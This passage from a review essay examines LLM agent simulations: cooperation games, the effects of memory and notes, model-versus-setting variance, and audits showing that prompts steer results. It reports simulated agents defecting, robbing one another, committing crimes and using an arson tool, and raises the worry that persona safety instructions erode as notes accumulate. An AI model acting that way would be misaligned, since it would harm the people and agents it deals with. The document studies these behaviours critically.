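To find out how the models' reasoning changes, Liu and colleagues counted words in more than 378,000 written explanations. When the history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, defensive words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as frequent, but cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer, dropping from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand words in GPT-OSS-20B's explanations. In the combinations where cooperation survived, the explanations contained a larger share of words about the future. But an agent that has stopped cooperating has less reason to write about trust, so these differences in wording could be a result of the decline in cooperation rather than its cause.

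The researchers therefore changed the reasoning directly. They collected explanations from the Public Goods Game and had a Llama model grade each one on how forward-looking and coherent it was and how closely it referred to the history. After further filtering, they used 1,751 of the best to fine-tune Mistral-7B, or train it further on a small set of examples. After this fine-tuning, the model's cooperation with 80 rounds shown rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in the Public Goods Game, from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma.

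The training examples came from only one game, so the improvement in the other three suggests that the model learned a way of reasoning. But it may have learned something simpler. Of the forward-looking explanations, 98% ended in cooperation, even though nobody selected them for that. The cooperative answer in the Public Goods Game is A0, and in the prompts Liu and colleagues print, A0 is also the cooperative answer in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game. A model that had only learned to answer A0 would look perfectly cooperative in all three. The Traveler's Dilemma tests for this, because A0 is the lowest claim there and cooperation means A3. The fine-tuned model passed this test, although 12% to 25% of the repeats ended in a race to the bottom at some history lengths.

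In another experiment, the models gave only their move, without written reasoning. When shown 80 rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of its Trust Game decisions with written reasoning and 100% without it. Removing the reasoning raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation from 8.0% to 85.2% in the Traveler's Dilemma, and Gemma's from 35.3% to 100%. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents use much of their written reasoning to list past defections, which makes another defection easier to justify.

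These are the largest differences for each model, and the full results are more mixed. Gemma contributed in 53% of its Public Goods decisions with reasoning and in none without it. Even without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 96.8% to 25.3%, so reasoning can worsen the decline but isn't necessary for it. A constant cooperation rate of 100% may mean a model is ignoring the history and giving its default answer, which would keep it from retaliating for past defections but leave it open to exploitation.

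The results without reasoning look wrong where the models were shown three rounds of history. Gemma contributed 79.2% of the time in the Public Goods Game there, but never contributed at any other history length. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 60.9% of the time in the Trust Game, but 100% of the time with any other number of rounds above zero. Both figures are much closer to the results with reasoning (71.0% and 50.8%), so they may come from runs with the wrong prompt. The comparison at 80 rounds doesn't depend on them.

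### A hundred agents that can walk away

The players in those games cannot leave each other. In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) let 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash move around a square of 500 by 500 units whose opposite edges join up. They adapted the Social Particle Swarm, a model whose agents originally followed hand-written rules. At each of 500 steps, an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with everyone within 50 units. It either cooperates with all of them or defects against all of them, and can also move up to 20 units in any direction.

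The payoff from each neighbour depends on distance:

*payoff = g / (1 + distance)*

Here *g* is 1 if both agents cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other agent gets −2. An agent therefore gains points for each neighbour that cooperates and loses points for each that defects, whatever it does itself. This gives agents a reason to move close to cooperators and away from defectors. An agent with no neighbours loses nothing.

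Hishiki and colleagues gave each agent scores for five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism, drawn at random around the human average. Each agent's memory held both players' moves and the payoff from its last 0, 1, 2 or 3 encounters with each opponent, and the agent kept this record even if the opponent left and came back later. They ran each condition ten times, and then ran a version without personalities three times.

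| Encounters remembered | Cooperation rate, with personalities | Average neighbours, with personalities | Cooperation rate, no personalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 17.6 | 0.962 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 3.75 | 0.834 |
| 2 | 0.139 | 2.65 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 0.078 | 2.48 | 0.509 |

Agents with personalities but no memory gathered in large, stable groups of cooperators. When they remembered one encounter, groups formed, defectors broke them up, and new groups formed. When they remembered three, they scattered and defected. Agents that remembered two or three encounters were keeping away from one another, since they had fewer neighbours than the 3.1 or so that an agent placed at random on this square would have.

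Hishiki and colleagues describe cooperation without personalities as broadly maintained, which fits the results for one or two remembered encounters better than the result for three, where cooperation had almost halved. Still, memory and personalities clearly strengthen each other's effect. Adding personalities lowered cooperation by only 6 percentage points when agents had no memory, but by 43 points when they remembered three encounters. The researchers explain that some personalities, such as the least agreeable, are prone to defect, and that memory then lets distrust of these agents spread. More agreeable agents did tend to cooperate more (the correlation was 0.55 with one remembered encounter). The prompt also asked agents to explain their choices in terms of their personality and past encounters, which may have encouraged anxious characters to react to every past defection against them.

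Accidents add to the distrust. The program reverses 3% of all moves at random, so an agent with 17 neighbours will see an accidental defection about every second step, even if they all mean to cooperate. An agent can't tell these accidents from deliberate defections, and if it has a memory, it keeps a record of them.

Hishiki and colleagues also measured the tone of the sentences in which agents mentioned the past. On a scale from −1 to 1, it fell from 0.60 without memory to −0.24 with a memory of three encounters, and they take this as evidence that the model interprets a longer memory more negatively. A similar fall appears in the first 30 steps, so the tone was already more negative before cooperation collapsed. But half of the agents start out as defectors, so the early records contain many real defections to complain about. The agents also had to give their move before their reasons,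 so these sentences can't have influenced the move they explain.

The results come from one fairly old model. The first version of the paper also covered Gemma 3 4B, but the revised version leaves those results out until the researchers have checked them further.

### Why agents without memory cooperate in one study and defect in the other

In both studies, agents with some history cooperated less when they had more of it. The results for agents with no history seem to conflict. These agents cooperated less than half the time in 24 of the 28 combinations that Liu and colleagues tested, but about 90% of the time in the Social Particle Swarm. However, "no memory" meant something different in each study, as a comparison of the two Prisoner's Dilemmas shows.

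| | Liu and colleagues | Hishiki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent without memory sees | The rules, but none of the other player's moves | Each neighbour's position and current move, and its own total score |
| Can it avoid a defector? | No | Yes |
| Result of mutual defection | A gain of 100 points | A loss |
| When it writes its reasons | Before the move | After the move |
| Where defections come from | The players' own choices | Also the random starting moves and the 3% of reversed moves |

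In the first study, an agent with no history can't see what the other player did in earlier rounds. If it reasons carefully, it will notice that it can't reward or punish the other player, which leaves little reason to cooperate in a single round. The prompt didn't make this clearer, because it still told the agent that the other player would see its move later. In the second study, an agent without memory can see who is cooperating now and move towards them, so it doesn't need to remember defectors to avoid them.

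The timing of the reasoning may matter even more. When Liu and colleagues asked for the move alone, all seven models cooperated between 87% and 100% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma with no history. Gemma's rate rose from 2.7% to 99.9%. The agents in the Social Particle Swarm also choose before they explain, so these results would roughly predict their high cooperation rate. The prediction works only for the Prisoner's Dilemma, because in the Trust Game models with no history almost never cooperated, whether they reasoned or not.

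Even a short memory sharply reduced cooperation in the second study, while most models in the first kept cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma with 80 rounds shown. The difference probably lies in what the memories contained. When two copies of a cooperative model start a game together, their log shows no defections, but in a crowd where half the agents begin as defectors, nearly every agent remembers being defected against. This explanation fits the experiment with invented histories, but nobody has tested it in the swarm itself. A simple test would be to start every agent as a cooperator and switch off the random reversals.

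Even then, the size of the first drop would be hard to explain. Agents that remember one encounter learn little beyond what they can already see, yet their cooperation rate fell from 0.899 to 0.260. Perhaps reading a record of being cheated, with the points lost, affects the model more than seeing a defector nearby.

### Notes and self-descriptions in longer worlds

There is much less evidence on the effects of notes and self-descriptions. Researchers can reset a log to any length, but an agent's notes depend on what happened to it and what it chose to write down, so two experimental conditions soon differ in more than memory.

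Ng and colleagues built MicroVerse to track how agents rewrite their self-descriptions. They placed 25 characters, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert where agents die when they run out of water. The characters range from a kindly teacher to a poisoner. Each begins with a fixed profile and an editable copy of it. Agents score the importance of each new note from 1 to 10. When an agent's scores add up to a set threshold, the program shows it both profiles and its most important notes, and prompts it to decide whether to revise the editable profile.

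Across nine runs of up to 300 steps, the agents added 111 moral limits to their profiles. The largest group, 27 limits, was about not deceiving themselves. One character added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Ng and colleagues do not treat this as self-knowledge. They never mention self-deception in their prompts, but they do put an old self and a current self side by side and ask whether anything has changed. The scoring guide may also contribute, because it reserves the two highest scores for events such as witnessing a death, nearly crossing a core moral limit or betraying a central value. Notes about moral moments are therefore the most likely to be retrieved when the agent reconsiders its profile.

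In a separate set of 40-step runs, Ng and colleagues varied the threshold. Five agents revised their profiles at a threshold of 40, two at 80 and one at 150, mostly because a lower threshold gives agents more chances to revise. In the first set of runs with different rates of water loss, nine of the 25 agents changed their profiles when water drained slowly and four did when it drained faster, but no agent survived the faster drain to the end. Dead agents can't revise their profiles, so these figures don't show that scarcity makes characters more stable.

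The study also doesn't connect the profiles to behaviour. One trader, Hale, rewrote its profile five times in a single run, and came to describe itself as capable of self-deception, without completing a trade. "Identity drift" here means that the text of a profile changed. To learn whether behaviour changed too, researchers would have to compare what agents did before and after a revision, or give the revised profile to a fresh agent and watch what it does.

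Luo ran one simulation without the layered memory summaries, in which five agents, all using the small model Qwen3-8B, shared an apartment for 52 simulated weeks. No agents died, and none died in the runs with summaries either. This shows only that the program works without summaries, because Luo didn't compare what the agents did in the two conditions. In earlier short trial runs, the agents' weekly reflections became word-for-word repetition after three to five weeks. The repetition stopped when Luo varied the review questions, so it may have come from the questions more than from the memory. Shorter simulations give clearer results. In the Energy Society, for example, agents that couldn't see past rounds attempted harder jobs.

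The best experiment on long-term notes swapped them between agents. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 agents running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B three social platforms and no task. Each agent had a fixed persona and wrote its own notes over about 65 simulated hours. The program saved copies of the agents at set times, so the researchers could test a copy without affecting the simulated world.

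One world included an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. A copy of an ordinary agent kept its own persona but received the authoritarian's notes, and a copy of the authoritarian received an ordinary agent's notes. All the copies took a personality test with 105 measures. On a scale where 0 is the average ordinary agent and 1 is the authoritarian, the ordinary persona with authoritarian notes scored 0.66, and the authoritarian persona with ordinary notes scored 0.64. Over twenty such pairs, swapping either the notes or the persona moved an agent about 60% of the way towards the other agent, and swapping the notes moved it slightly further.

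The two effects add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap. One reason may be that the authoritarian agent wrote its notes in its own voice, so a model that receives them also gets some of its persona. The experiment shows that notes can strongly change what a model does, but it doesn't show that events alone would do so.

Alisch and colleagues also tested live behaviour by restarting a world after two agents had swapped notes and conversation histories. Each agent began to act like the other from its next turn. The conversation histories may have caused much of this change, since cheating in Vaid's experiments carried over more strongly in a continued conversation than through notes.

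All twenty pairs used the same authoritarian agent, in one world and on one model. Alisch and colleagues warn that a safety instruction in an agent's persona may hold when the agent starts work and weaken as its notes build up. They haven't tested this, and an ordinary agent's own notes would probably change it more slowly than notes suddenly transplanted from an extreme character.

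## Does the setting matter more than the model?

Behaviour can change with either the setting or the model. GPT-OSS-20B mostly stopped cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it saw 80 past rounds instead of 2. In Emergence World, the Gemini town had hundreds of crimes and the Claude town had none. These examples don't settle which matters more, because it isn't clear what size of change in setting is comparable to a given change of model.

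To compare the effects of model and setting fairly, researchers need to run every model in every setting. They can then estimate how much of the variation in the results is associated with the model, with the setting, and with particular combinations of the two.

### Dividing up the variation

Suppose *M* models each run in *S* settings. The results fill a table in which each cell *y* holds one outcome, such as a cooperation rate. If *μ* is the average of all the cells, the total variation is the sum of their squared distances from it:

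*total = Σ (y − μ)²*

This total splits exactly into three parts:

*model = S × Σ (model's average − μ)²*

*setting = M × Σ (setting's average − μ)²*

*interaction = Σ (y − model's average − setting's average + μ)²*

The model part is large when some models score higher than others across all settings, and the setting part is large when some settings raise or lower every model's scores. The interaction measures how much the models differ in their response to the setting. It would be zero if a change of setting moved every model's score by the same amount, because each cell would then equal its model's average plus its setting's average minus *μ*. Dividing each part by the total gives its share.

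The cooperation rates Liu and colleagues report for the Public Goods Game are a good example because all seven models played it with every history length.

| Cooperation rate (%) by rounds shown | 0 | 2 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 8.2 | 74.0 | 53.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.2 | 43.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.0 | 75.4 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 3.8 | 82.6 | 45.8 |
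| Mistral-7B | 65.6 | 74.9 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11.2 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Average | 13.7 | 78.5 | 50.9 |

In the columns for 2 and 80 rounds, the model accounts for 67% of the variation, memory for 19% and the interaction between them for 13%. The overall average of these two columns is 64.7, and each column's average lies 13.8 points from it, so memory contributes 7 × (13.8² + 13.8²), or about 2,666. The models' own averages run from 24.4 for GPT-OSS-20B to 99.9 for Llama-3.3-70B. Their squared distances from 64.7 add up to 4,644, and the model contributes twice that, 9,288, because there are two settings. The interaction contributes 1,817, which brings the total to about 13,772.

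The same calculation gives very different answers for other columns and rows of the same table.

| Comparison | Model | Memory | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 80 rounds | 67.4% | 19.4% | 13.2% |
| 0 and 2 rounds | 12.9% | 73.2% | 14.0% |
| 0 and 80 rounds | 38.3% | 28.5% | 33.2% |
| All nine history lengths | 45.4% | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| 2 and 80 rounds, without Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 36.8% | 52.1% | 11.2% |

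The shares attributed to memory and to the model depend on which models and settings are compared, so they aren't fixed properties of language models. Comparing 2 rounds of memory with 80 would suggest that the model matters more than three times as much as memory, while comparing no memory with 2 rounds would suggest that memory matters more than five times as much as the model. Leaving out the two models that almost always cooperate raises memory's share from 19% to 52%, even though the other five behave the same as before.

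In the zero-memory column, the 500 rounds are in effect separate one-shot games, as Liu and colleagues explain in a footnote. Going from 0 to 2 rounds therefore does more than lengthen the memory, and someone could reasonably object that the 73% measures a change of game. They also note there that the spread in this column is across rounds, while in the other columns it is across repeats. This doesn't affect the shares, which use only the averages, but the column can't show how much the results would vary between repeats.

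That variation matters because the calculation uses only one number per cell, so chance differences between runs are included in all three parts. When 2 rounds are compared with 80, the spreads Liu and colleagues report suggest that chance makes up less than 5% of the total. Nearly all of that chance share comes from Llama-4-Scout, whose repeated runs with 80 rounds differed widely.

### The same payoffs in different units

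In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, presented as a police interrogation. Each player's goal was to keep its total penalty low. Both received a penalty of 2 if they cooperated and 6 if they defected. If only one defected, that player received no penalty and the other received 10. The researchers multiplied all of these penalties by a constant between 0.01 and 1,000. This changes the units but not the incentives, so it should make no difference to how the model plays.

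The 12,000 games, assembled in August and September 2026, cover six models, ten scales and five languages. The table shows cooperation rates at five of the scales.

| Cooperation rate (%) by payoff scale | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 68.2 |
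| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64.1 | 64.8 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 86.5 |

Across all combinations, the model accounted for 44.8% of the variation, the payoff scale for 4.3% and the language for 1.2%. The interaction between model and scale accounted for another 19.1%, and the interaction between model and language for 18.0%. The remaining 12.6% came from the interaction between language and scale and the interaction of all three factors.

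The model's main effect is ten times as large as the payoff scale's, but the scale's is small partly because the models moved in different directions and cancelled one another out. Grok's cooperation rose by more than 50 points between the smallest and the largest penalties, while Qwen's fell slightly. In the five-model analysis, which leaves out Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because Google offered it only as a preview, the scale accounts for 5.8%. Removing Grok as well cuts this to 0.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, yet each of the four remaining models still responds to the scale when analysed separately.

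The scale affected behaviour from the first round, before any history of play could have influenced it. Grok's cooperation varied by 76 points between scales when an agent had read only its instructions and the penalties. Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, such as payoffs below 1 being rare in the texts models learn from, but their experiment can't separate them.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the shares. The Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the outcomes as penalties but instruct the agent to maximise its reward, so the figures for language include the effect of a contradictory prompt. Each prompt also describes the agent as either cooperative or selfish, and each cell averages over the two versions. Qwen cooperated 7.2% of the time when described as cooperative and 79.8% when described as selfish, perhaps because a cooperative suspect is one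 who helps the police. This difference of 73 points is larger than any effect of the payoff scale on Qwen, but it doesn't appear in the shares.

### Models and the software around them

An agent's harness is also part of its setting. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models inside five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each model-harness pair attempted 107 medical tasks three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. The agents worked alone, and the study measured how well they did the tasks rather than how they treated anyone.

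Because Wang and colleagues repeated every combination, they could separate chance from the interaction. They calculated the shares within each type of task.

| Type of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Processing clinical data | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
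| Working in a web browser | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

The harness mattered most where an agent had to find one fact in a history too long to fit into its prompt, which makes sense because the harness controls what the model reads. In clinical data processing, where agents rarely succeeded, chance accounted for more of the variation than the model did. Anyone who ran each combination only once would have attributed this chance variation to the model, the harness or their interaction.

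Much of the harness effect came from whether the agent delivered an answer at all. For the calculation and patient-history tasks, Wang and colleagues compared the harnesses on questions that the model had answered under all five. In eight of ten comparisons, the average scores on these questions differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the share of runs that produced an answer differed by as much as 54 percentage points.

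The result here also depended on which models were compared. Wang and colleagues divided the variation in scores across harnesses, with the model fixed, by the variation across models, with the harness fixed. On the patient-history tasks, this ratio was 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with only three of them. They cite an earlier study of coding tasks that found a ratio of 7.8. That study used three leading models, which are probably closer in ability than five open models of very different quality, so changing the model would affect scores less.

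### The same decision in different words

Two other studies kept the decision the same and changed only the text around it. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) took seven standard one-shot games from economics and wrote 40 versions of each, all with the same choices and payoffs. A player might be "Employee 47" in one version and "Player A" in another. They tested GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

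For each game, Dong and colleagues fitted a simple equation that predicts a model's choice from the payoffs. They fitted it once on a group of wordings and once on a new wording that the group didn't include, and then compared the two sets of predictions for the new wording. Their measure is the total variation distance:

*distance = the largest gap in average score between the two equations, under any rule that scores a prediction and the actual choice from 0 to 1*

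A distance of 0 means that the equation from the other wordings works as well as one fitted to the new wording. The average distance was 0.349. It was 0.052 when models chose between lotteries, 0.464 in the Public Goods Game, and 0.525 in both the Trust Game and the Dictator Game, where one player decides how much of a sum to give away. The averages for the four models ranged only from 0.308 to 0.437. The effect of wording on behaviour therefore varied more between games than between models, and it was greatest in games about sharing and trust, which are closest to the situations in shared worlds.

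Written reasoning reduced the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326, though the distance did not fall in every game. It helped a great deal when the prompt contained an explicit payoff table. In the Ultimatum Game, where a player can reject an unfair offer, it made behaviour depend more on the wording. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, came close to the best of the other models in each of the three games it played.

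These distances can make the effect of wording look larger than it usually is. The measure is the worst case over every possible scoring rule, and it depends on how often predictions differ, regardless of how much, so a small but consistent shift can produce a high figure. In another test, Dong and colleagues predicted the choices from the payoffs, then added which wording was used as a predictor. This explained only 7.6 percentage points more of the variation in choices, or 3.4 points when the models reasoned in writing.

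Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, changed the whole story, so that an agent investigates a disease outbreak, an IT fault or a diamond theft. All three games have four stages, six locations and the same four kinds of action (reading documents, talking to people, running tests and moving around). The researchers ran Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B with ten personas, for 1,890 sessions in total.

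Agents talked most in the disease story, read most in the IT story and ran the most tests in the theft story. For these three kinds of action, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variation as the persona did. The IT story had five characters to talk to and the others had seven, but that difference is much too small to explain why talking made up 28.6% of actions in the disease story and 6.2% in the IT story.

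The agents weren't simply adapting to what each game required, since talking more went with failure in the disease story for two of the three models. The habits also persisted when the researchers replaced the action names with meaningless codes, and in GPT-4o's disease investigations the share of talking rose from 31% to 52%. Wang, Lester and Srivastava conclude that models pick up these habits from texts in which doctors consult people and engineers read documentation. They correctly predicted that a new story about a kitchen would produce more talking than the average of the other three.

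The figure of 5 to 31 times compares the story with the persona, which are both part of the setting, so it doesn't show that the story matters more than the model. The researchers analysed each model separately and did not measure how much the choice of model matters. They do report that the stories affected all three models in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.96.

### The case for each side

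In studies that vary both the model and the setting, the model usually accounts for the largest single share of the variation. Its share was 44.8% in the payoff study and 57.5% in the medical one, and it also mattered more than the agents' starting rules in the richer of Gupta and colleagues' two lakes. But the changes to the setting were fairly mild. These studies varied the units of the payoffs, the language of the prompt, which of five working harnesses was used, or one sentence about how to fish. None of them removed an agent's memory or changed the order in which agents act.

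Stronger changes of setting can account for much more of the variation. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's deadlock rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 allow the same calculation for a world that agents actually share. Whether the five agents acted at once or took turns accounts for 46% of the variation in deadlocks, the model for 23% and the interaction between the two for 31%. These shares are rough because they come from only four models and two settings. The average effect of taking turns can also mislead, since it helped every model except Claude Opus 4.5.

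In the payoff study, everything except the model's main effect involves the setting (the scale or the language), and this accounts for 55% of the variation. Everything that involves the model accounts for 91%. These shares overlap because interactions between the model and the setting count toward both. The interaction is large, so the effects of the model and the setting aren't separate, and asking which matters more assumes that they are.

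A large interaction between model and setting makes it risky to apply a result from one model to another. In the Public Goods table, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B both cooperated in at least three quarters of their decisions when they could see 2 rounds. With 80 rounds, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated and GPT-OSS-120B hardly ever did. The ranking of the models can also change. Mistral-7B was by far the most cooperative without any history but only fourth of seven with 80 rounds, so its cooperation in one-shot games would have been a poor reason to choose it for a long one.

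Part of an interaction between model and setting can come from how the outcome is measured. Between 2 and 80 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell by 38 percentage points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 71, but relative to their starting rates, the falls were 88% and 95%. GPT-OSS-20B started closer to zero, so its rate couldn't fall by as many points. Llama-3.3-70B differs from both on either measure, because its cooperation didn't fall at all.

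Some settings do affect different models in much the same way. The three models that investigated outbreaks and thefts changed their habits in similar ways, so a test of one would have been a good guide to the others. In the payoff study, however, responses to the scale were negatively correlated in six of the ten pairs of models in the main analysis. Models that have learned from similar texts may share an idea of what a detective does but react differently to a penalty of 0.06. Researchers can't tell in advance which kind of setting they have, so they need to test it on several models.

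## Do the results come from the world or from the wording of the prompts?

The shared world may contribute little to a simulation's results. An experimenter can write a result into the prompt without meaning to. If a prompt tells agents to distrust their neighbours and they do, the experiment has shown only that the model follows instructions. Even without such an instruction, an agent may recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma or an overfished lake from the many texts about them in the model's training data, and act as the textbooks predict.

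Sometimes a prompt plainly tells agents to do what they end up doing. In *Artificial Leviathan*, the GPT-3.5 agents that robbed one another had a prompt telling them to rob when food ran short. Most such instructions are less obvious, and finding out how common they are requires an audit of many prompts.

### An audit of 576 simulations

The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* audits 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym of its six criteria. The table shows the share of studies that met each criterion, for the whole sample and for two of its 28 subject areas.

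| Criterion | What it requires | All studies | Public goods and shared resources | Open-ended agent societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values, personality or role | 85.4% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do, not to statistics supplied by the researcher | 92.6% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Memory | Agents act repeatedly and keep something from earlier rounds | 83.5% | 95.5% | 100% |
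| Minimal-Control | The prompt doesn't steer agents towards the result | 46.7% | 57.9% | 37.5% |
| Unawareness | Models can't work out from the instructions what the experiment tests | 37.7% | 10.5% | 87.5% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people, not just with a theory | 36.1% | 29.6% | 0% |

Of the 576 studies, 91.1% failed at least one criterion, only 14 met all six, and the rest published too little to judge. The 91.1% includes studies whose only fault is that they never compared their agents with people, so the problem is less serious than the figure suggests.

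The Minimal-Control and Unawareness criteria bear most directly on whether the prompt produced the result. To test them, the auditors gave each study's prompts to six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models correctly identified what the experiment was about in 65.2% of cases, and in 50.6% they said the instructions steered agents more than necessary. A study failed a criterion if at least three of the six models flagged it, so the shares in the table differ slightly from these averages.

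The figure for steering is rough because results varied widely across the six models. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% of the prompts, while Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27%. Human experts also judged 33 of the simulations, and the models' agreement with them averaged 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models often flagged personality traits that the experts considered a legitimate way to make agents differ.

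The 65.2% may overstate how often the original agents recognised the experiment, because models from 2026 were examining prompts that had often gone to much older ones. A GPT-3.5 agent may not have recognised an experiment that Claude Sonnet 5 can name. In a pilot with 39 papers and earlier models, the recognition rate was 50.8%. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the pilot covered different papers, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

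Open-ended societies concealed their purpose far more often than public-goods studies did. The Public Goods Game is recognisable in almost any wording, whereas a town with a library, shops and a newspaper doesn't resemble any one textbook experiment. The samples are small because many other studies published too little for the auditors to judge. The percentages are consistent with seven of eight societies and two of 19 public-goods studies concealing their purpose. The same eight societies did worse than average on steering, and only three passed. A prompt may therefore hide what a simulation is testing and still largely determine how the model behaves.

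### Five experiments run again

The auditors also reproduced five published experiments. They chose experiments with released code that had failed Minimal-Control or Unawareness, so we can't use the outcomes to estimate how many results across the field would fail.

In two of the five, deleting a single instruction changed the result. One simulated the spread of fake news among 30 GPT-3.5 agents, who talked to one another for 20 rounds after the program had planted a false story with two of them. The original prompt told the agents that people show confirmation bias and that they should too. With this instruction, 56.1% of agents believed the story at the end, and without it 32.8% still did. Agents given the instruction repeated it in their reasoning, while the others often wanted independent verification first. When the auditors reworded the prompts, the gap shrank from 23 points to 16,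 so it depends partly on incidental phrasing.

The other was a telephone game, in which 15 GPT-3.5 agents passed a message down a chain. The original prompt asked them to relay it "as accurately as possible", and the message drifted faster under a neutral prompt without that phrase. The auditors also report no statistically significant difference in drift between the neutral prompt and one that told agents to be inaccurate. This is weak evidence that those two prompts have the same effect, because the published estimate of the difference between them (0.044) is four times the estimate for the original and neutral prompts (0.011) but much noisier.

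The remaining three reproductions changed the experiments more extensively. One concerned the theory of social balance, which predicts that three people will settle into certain stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the prompt stated who liked whom, three agents running on Llama 3 70B ended in a balanced pattern in 60.7% of 640 runs, and agents often named the theory in their reasoning. The auditors then made the agents find out about one another by talking, gave them different personalities and concealed the purpose of the experiment. The share fell to 34.4%, and an agent whose two friends were enemies usually remarked on it but stayed friends with both. Talking alone made almost no difference. The fall came with the different personalities (14 points) and the concealed purpose (26 points), and these effects probably overlap, since the whole fall was only 26 points.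 The new version also measured friendship differently, using a program that scores the tone of what agents write about each other, so scoring errors may explain some of the fall.

In the test of the herd effect, GPT-4o-mini answered 2,152 multiple-choice questions and could then switch to an answer that others preferred. The odds of switching were about 1.5 times as high when the original prompt only stated how many agents had chosen that answer as when the agent talked with peers who favoured it. The auditors attribute the difference to the original prompt revealing the experiment to the model. But being told that ten others disagree may also put more pressure on an agent than a short conversation does.

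The fifth result survived the auditors' changes. Agents joined a social network one at a time and each chose up to three friends. In the original version, newcomers saw how many friends everybody had, which makes it easy to guess the hypothesis that popular agents attract more friends. The auditors hid these counts and had each newcomer talk to every member instead. A few agents still became far more popular than the rest, and the distribution of friends was statistically indistinguishable from the original one. A result can therefore be sound even when the experiment is easy to recognise.

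According to the abstract, such findings often vanish or reverse, but most of these five shrank, and none clearly reversed. The models the auditors name for the first four date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models recognise experiments more easily, which could make the problem worse, but nobody has retested the five findings on them.

### What the prompts in Emergence World ask for

Akkil and colleagues published their prompts, so anyone can apply the Minimal-Control question to their towns by asking whether the reported behaviour would plausibly disappear if one removed an instruction that the program doesn't need.

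Much of the conflict may come from the wording of the prompts. Anchor's role description opens with "You manufacture productive conflict" and adds that complacency is the enemy. Kade is told to take the risks that other agents avoid, and its prompt includes the line "If you're not risking something real, you're not doing your job." Blackbox is told to trade, expose or weaponise whatever it finds out about the others. Every agent is also told, in capitals, that it will die if its energy reaches zero, and that it loses energy and influence faster by talking or watching than by acting. An agent can regain influence by punching someone. The description of the arson tool tells an agent to use it only if its character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which limits when the agent may use the tool but also suggests a motive for using it.

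The same doubt applies to the peaceful achievements. On the first day in the Claude town, the agents passed a dozen measures that Akkil and colleagues describe as spontaneous, beginning with Flora's tax on inactive agents. But Flora's role description instructs it to push for taxes and penalties, and states that the economy should punish inaction. In the mixed town, the two Claude agents wrote papers that cited one another, and one of them, Lovely, published predictions with probabilities to score later. Lovely also built a brick monument to the agents who had died. Akkil and colleagues present all this as behaviour that short tests can't reveal, but the shared prompt describes scientific exploration as the richest calling in the town, Kade's role includes betting publicly on predictions, and Lovely's is to preserve the town's history and create rituals. The prompt doesn't mention a monument,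 so Lovely came up with that itself, but it was serving a purpose its role had given it.

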